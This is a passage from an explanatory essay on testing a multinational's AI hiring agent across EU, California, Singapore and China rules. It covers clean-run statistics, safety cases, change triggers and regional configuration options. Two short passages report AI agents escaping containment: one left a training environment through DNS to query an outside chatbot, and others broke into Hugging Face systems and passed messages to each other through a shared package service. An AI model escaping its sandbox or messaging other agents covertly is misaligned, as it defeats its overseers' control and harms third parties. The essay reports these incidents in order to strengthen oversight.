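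Covering every set of three takes about a dozen tests, and every set of four about two dozen. NIST recommends covering sets of four to six, and warns that even this doesn't guarantee finding every defect. The multinational can easily run two dozen tests. But the NIST studies are about conventional software, which usually fails every time the conditions for a fault are present. A language model might make a mistake in one run out of 500 under the same conditions, so a single run of each configuration would probably miss it.

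### How many clean runs it takes

The calculation works like the one for planted errors. If the agent fails in a share $p$ of runs, the 95% upper bound after $n$ clean, independent runs is the value of $p$ that solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{which gives}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n} \text{ for large } n.$$

Six clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the company needs about 3,000 clean runs per configuration, or 24,000 for all eight. If one of the 3,000 fails, the company needs about 4,700 runs in total to support the same claim. If engineers fix the fault instead, they have to start counting again because the agent has changed.

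If the agent proposes 75,000 rejections a year, even a 0.1% error rate would mean 75 faulty ones. Showing that it makes fewer than one faulty rejection a year would take about 225,000 test runs without an error.

Each of the eight bounds also has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be about a third. To be 95% confident in all eight together, the company needs about 5,100 runs for each one, or 41,000 in total.

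Pooling the results can hide a higher failure rate in one configuration. With 24,000 clean runs, the company could correctly say that the average failure rate is below 0.0125%. But if one configuration accounted for all the failures, its own rate could still be 0.1%, so an EU regulator would learn very little about the EU configuration from the average.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and that the test applications resemble real ones. Three thousand copies of one CV under different names would mostly repeat the same test. IMDA recommends varied test data, repeated runs and small changes to the same input. None of this gives a bound for applicants who try to deceive the agent, because they choose the input most likely to fool it.

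If a person spent three minutes judging each run, 24,000 runs would take 1,200 hours. Software can do most of the judging, since it can check who received a letter and whether someone approved it. People still have to judge whether rejections were reasonable, at least in a sample of them.

Some properties need far fewer runs because the company can list every case. In one of IMDA's case studies, testers checked an internal agent at the property company City Developments Limited using seven accounts with different access rights and four areas of data, which makes 28 combinations. They asked increasingly indirect questions about data an account shouldn't reach, then compared the answers with those given to authorised accounts. The multinational could likewise test a recruiter's account from each place against the files of each place, which makes 16 combinations. Each combination still needs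 several conversations, because the model may refuse a question once and answer it the next time.

### A safety case for the core, extended by region

Test results need an argument that connects them to a claim. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to the developers of the most capable models but does not cover companies that build products on those models. The multinational can still use the method, though it will know much less than the developer about how the model was trained.

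The hiring agent's case could start with claims about the core and add others for each configuration:

| Part of the agent | Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | No letter goes to anyone who hasn't applied | A check of the address control in all 1,024 configurations | Every message passes through that control |
| EU | A recruiter approves every rejection | A check of the approval control, plus attempts to get round it | The list of approved recruiters is correct |
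| EU | Fewer than 0.1% of rejection letters contain another applicant's details | 3,000 clean runs | Real applications resemble the test ones |
| EU–Singapore | The same limit on other applicants' details | Its own 3,000 runs | The two sets of modules don't interfere in rarer cases |

To extend the case to a region, engineers show that the region's modules leave each of the core's assumptions true, then add the region's own claims. If a module adds a new way to send messages, the claim about letters doesn't carry over until the address control covers that new route. Guarantees such as equal treatment can't be extended from the core in this way, so each configuration needs separate evidence for them.

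OpenAI (2026) has layered its own governance documents similarly. Its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation, and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, applies parts of it to California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The newer document uses "systemic" for both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks, so one process can handle both. Documents are much easier to layer than software, because a paragraph about California can't change how one about the EU works.

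OpenAI began to adopt safety cases in September 2026. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September), it wrote that any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning should need structured safety documentation to continue. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

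The guidelines include useful ways to challenge a case. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a member of another team writes a dissent report identifying flaws in the argument and independently estimating the risk. The training team must respond. Senior leaders in research and safety then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice at the time.

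Its guidelines cover the training of frontier models, so they provide no evidence about a customer's hiring agent. But the multinational could easily produce a similar dissent report. Someone in Paris could try to refute the central team's case before approving an update, which would also help make the Paris office's approval more than a formality.

### What reopens the case

A safety case can fail without any change to the system if one of its assumptions turns out to be false. On 20 September, one of OpenAI's agents found a way out of a training environment through DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person started checking three minutes later, but the work didn't stop for two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable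 models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking. Its guidelines now call for a plan to pause every affected run if a new problem might invalidate a safety case.

Planned changes are easier to handle because the company can decide in advance what each one reopens.

| Change | What it can invalidate | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Every estimate, in every configuration | All 24,000 runs |
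| New tool | The claim that every message or file passes through a check | The core's checks, then runs in every configuration that has the tool |
| New law or court ruling | The legal reading behind a claim | Legal review, and tests if a module has to change |
| New EU module | Claims in the four configurations that include the EU | The tests for pairs or larger sets, then 12,000 runs |

IMDA suggests similar triggers for reviewing a change, plus unusual behaviour and shifts in how the company uses the agent. It also recommends sorting changes by risk, with a lighter review for minor ones such as refinements to the prompt. A lighter review of prompt edits is risky for a hiring agent, because rewording one sentence could change how the agent ranks people in every region. The multinational should treat a prompt edit as it would a small model update, at least until a few hundred runs show no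 difference in the rankings.

Version numbers help to link the safety case to the software it covers. Mavračić gives each policy card a version number and a section on who must approve changes, partly to prevent the documented rules from drifting from the ones in use. The safety case could name the versions of the model, tools and card that it covers, and the harness could be set to start only with those versions. An emergency fix would then need a quick approval with an expiry date.

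New models require the most testing. A company that changes its model four times a year and runs eight configurations needs 96,000 clean runs a year to keep its claims at 0.1%. It can skip some updates, but only while the developer supports the old version.

### One agent, several, or none

The multinational can avoid much of this testing by running fewer configurations. It has four options:

| Option | Cost | Usefulness | Consistency | Strength of guarantee |
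|---|---|---|---|---|
| One strictest version | 3,000 runs per model; more reviews everywhere | Every region loses whatever any regime forbids | High | Strongest, but impossible if rules contradict each other |
| Common core with modules | 24,000 runs per model | Each region keeps what its rules allow | Same model, different treatment | Shared for prohibitions, separate for most other claims |
| Separate agents | Four teams, and 12,000 runs if each changes model | Each can suit local rules and languages | Low, and likely to fall over time | Separate for everything, but faults spread less |
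| Withhold a feature or leave a market | Lost business, and work done by hand | None for the people affected | Low for a feature | Very strong if nobody finds a way round it |

For the hiring agent, the strictest version adds less work than one might expect, so it makes more sense to put approval in the core. Suppose Singapore accounts for a quarter of the 300 rejections a day, and the company considers reviewing only a tenth of those because the framework isn't binding. This would save about three and a half hours of work a day, but it would also add a module to maintain, weaken the check on irreversible decisions, and depart from IMDA's advice.

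This option works poorly for other rules. Storing everyone's data in every region that requires local storage would create new export problems, and keeping French files for four years because California requires it would be hard to defend under the GDPR.

Singapore's guidance supports dividing work between agents by task. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA tells companies to avoid a single "all-powerful" agent with unrestricted access and to use several agents with narrow, clearly defined rules. This improves security because an attacker who takes over a narrow agent can do less with it. The multinational could have one agent that ranks applicants, another that books interviews and a third that sends letters, and use the same three everywhere.

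Dividing by task also has drawbacks. IMDA warns that companies can lose track of their agents, that agents can misunderstand one another, and that tests of each agent alone won't predict everything they do together. Three agents with regional modules could be harder to test than one.

Stability Solutions, a company in IMDA's framework, divided its agents by who can reach them. Its 26 internal agents have access to as much company information as possible. When it built an agent to answer outsiders' questions, it gave that agent a separate memory containing only selected information and had employees vet incoming messages. A hiring agent deals with outsiders constantly, which is a good reason to keep it separate from the company's other agents, regardless of how its regional modules are handled.

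Agents are separate only if they share no service through which they can affect one another. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞, agents meant to be isolated from one another had been leaving messages in an internal service for software packages. Four regional hiring agents that share a calendar or document store could pass text to one another the same way, even unintentionally.

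### What companies have chosen

Large technology companies have used all of these options except, usually, the strictest version.

On 21 June 2024, Apple said it would withhold three features from EU users that year: its Apple Intelligence AI tools, improvements to screen sharing, and iPhone Mirroring, which shows a phone's screen on a Mac. It blamed uncertainty over the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, and said that being required to make the features work with rivals' products could endanger privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took the announcement as an admission that the features would restrict competition. Apple released Apple Intelligence on iPhones in the EU at the end of March 2025, five months after its American release, but did not release iPhone Mirroring there at the same time.

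In June 2024, Meta delayed launching its AI assistant in Europe after the Irish regulator asked it to postpone training on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta said that an assistant without local information would be second-rate. In March 2025, it chose a reduced feature over none and launched a text-only version there, using a model that it said it hadn't trained on EU users' data.

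In July 2024, Meta also said it wouldn't release its upcoming image-and-text models in the EU because of what it called the unpredictable regulatory environment. The licence for the first of these models, issued that September, excluded companies based in the EU but let people there use products that others had built with the models. An EU company therefore couldn't have put one in the common core of its agent, even for use in Singapore.

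Companies more often build a separate version for China. In February 2025, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said that Apple had chosen Alibaba's AI for iPhones in China. The phone would be much the same as elsewhere but would use a different model for some functions.

The closest case to the multinational's is LinkedIn, Microsoft's professional network, which many employers use for recruitment. In 2014, it opened a regional version of its site for China and accepted local censorship rules. In October 2021, it announced that it would close the site, citing a harder operating environment and greater compliance requirements. It replaced the site with a separate product, a jobs app without the most sensitive feature, the social feed and the ability to share posts. In May 2023, it announced that it would close the app too, because of competition and the economy.

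The companies gave these explanations themselves, and each had reasons to blame regulation or the market. The explanations are still good evidence that the choice is rarely permanent and that companies often withhold one feature long before they consider leaving a market.

### A procedure for the hiring agent

The multinational can make the choice separately for each feature and each rule, by asking four questions in order:

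1. Can one setting satisfy every regime at an acceptable cost? If so, put it in the core.
2. If not, can a module apply the local rule while leaving the core's assumptions true? If so, use a module.
3. If not, would a separate agent, perhaps with a different model or its own administrators, satisfy the rules? If so, compare its cost with the value of serving that place.
4. If no version would comply, or the separate agent costs too much, withhold the feature. Leave the market only if what remains isn't worth running.

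Having recruiters approve rejections passes the first question, so it goes in the core. California's notice and opt-out duties then no longer apply, so they don't need a module. Refusing to summarise career breaks also goes in the core, because refusing only in the EU would reveal where an applicant lives. If changes like these reduce the ten modules to six, the number of possible configurations falls from 1,024 to 64.

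Storage, deletion dates and legal labels in the log differ by place, and the software can apply them without changing the model's input, so they become modules. The regional stop control also becomes a module, provided that no two authorities demand the final say over the same configuration.

If the provider offers the model in China, the multinational can use the core with Chinese modules there and keep the data in the country. If not, the multinational needs a separate agent for China, with a model available there, its own tests and its own safety case. Recruiters would then transfer any application from Chengdu for a job in Lyon by hand, using one of the lawful export routes, so the multinational would no longer need the EU–China configuration.

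A conflict remains when the woman in Lyon applies for a job in San Francisco, because California may require the company to keep a file that the GDPR requires it to erase. No module or separate agent can fix that once both laws apply. The company can instead stop accepting applications for California jobs on its French site and stop the agent from forwarding French files to vacancies there. Applicants can still apply directly to the California subsidiary, but its lawyers would have to confirm that the GDPR doesn't apply to those applications, and some good candidates will never see the vacancy.

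With a separate agent in China, these choices leave the main agent with five configurations: the EU, California, Singapore, EU–Singapore and California–Singapore. Each new model then needs 18,000 clean runs, 15,000 for the main agent and 3,000 for the Chinese one, compared with 24,000 for the original eight configurations. The reduction comes entirely from not automating two kinds of cross-border application, EU–China and EU–California.

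Even then, the multinational should introduce the agent gradually. According to IMDA, Singapore's Government Technology Agency did this with its programming agents in October 2025. It limited them to its own employees and lower-risk systems, and blocked connections to outside tools. The hiring agent could start in one region by reading applications and booking interviews while recruiters write all the rejections. If the rejections it proposes match the recruiters' decisions for a few months, the company can let it draft the letters, and repeat the four questions before adding the next region.
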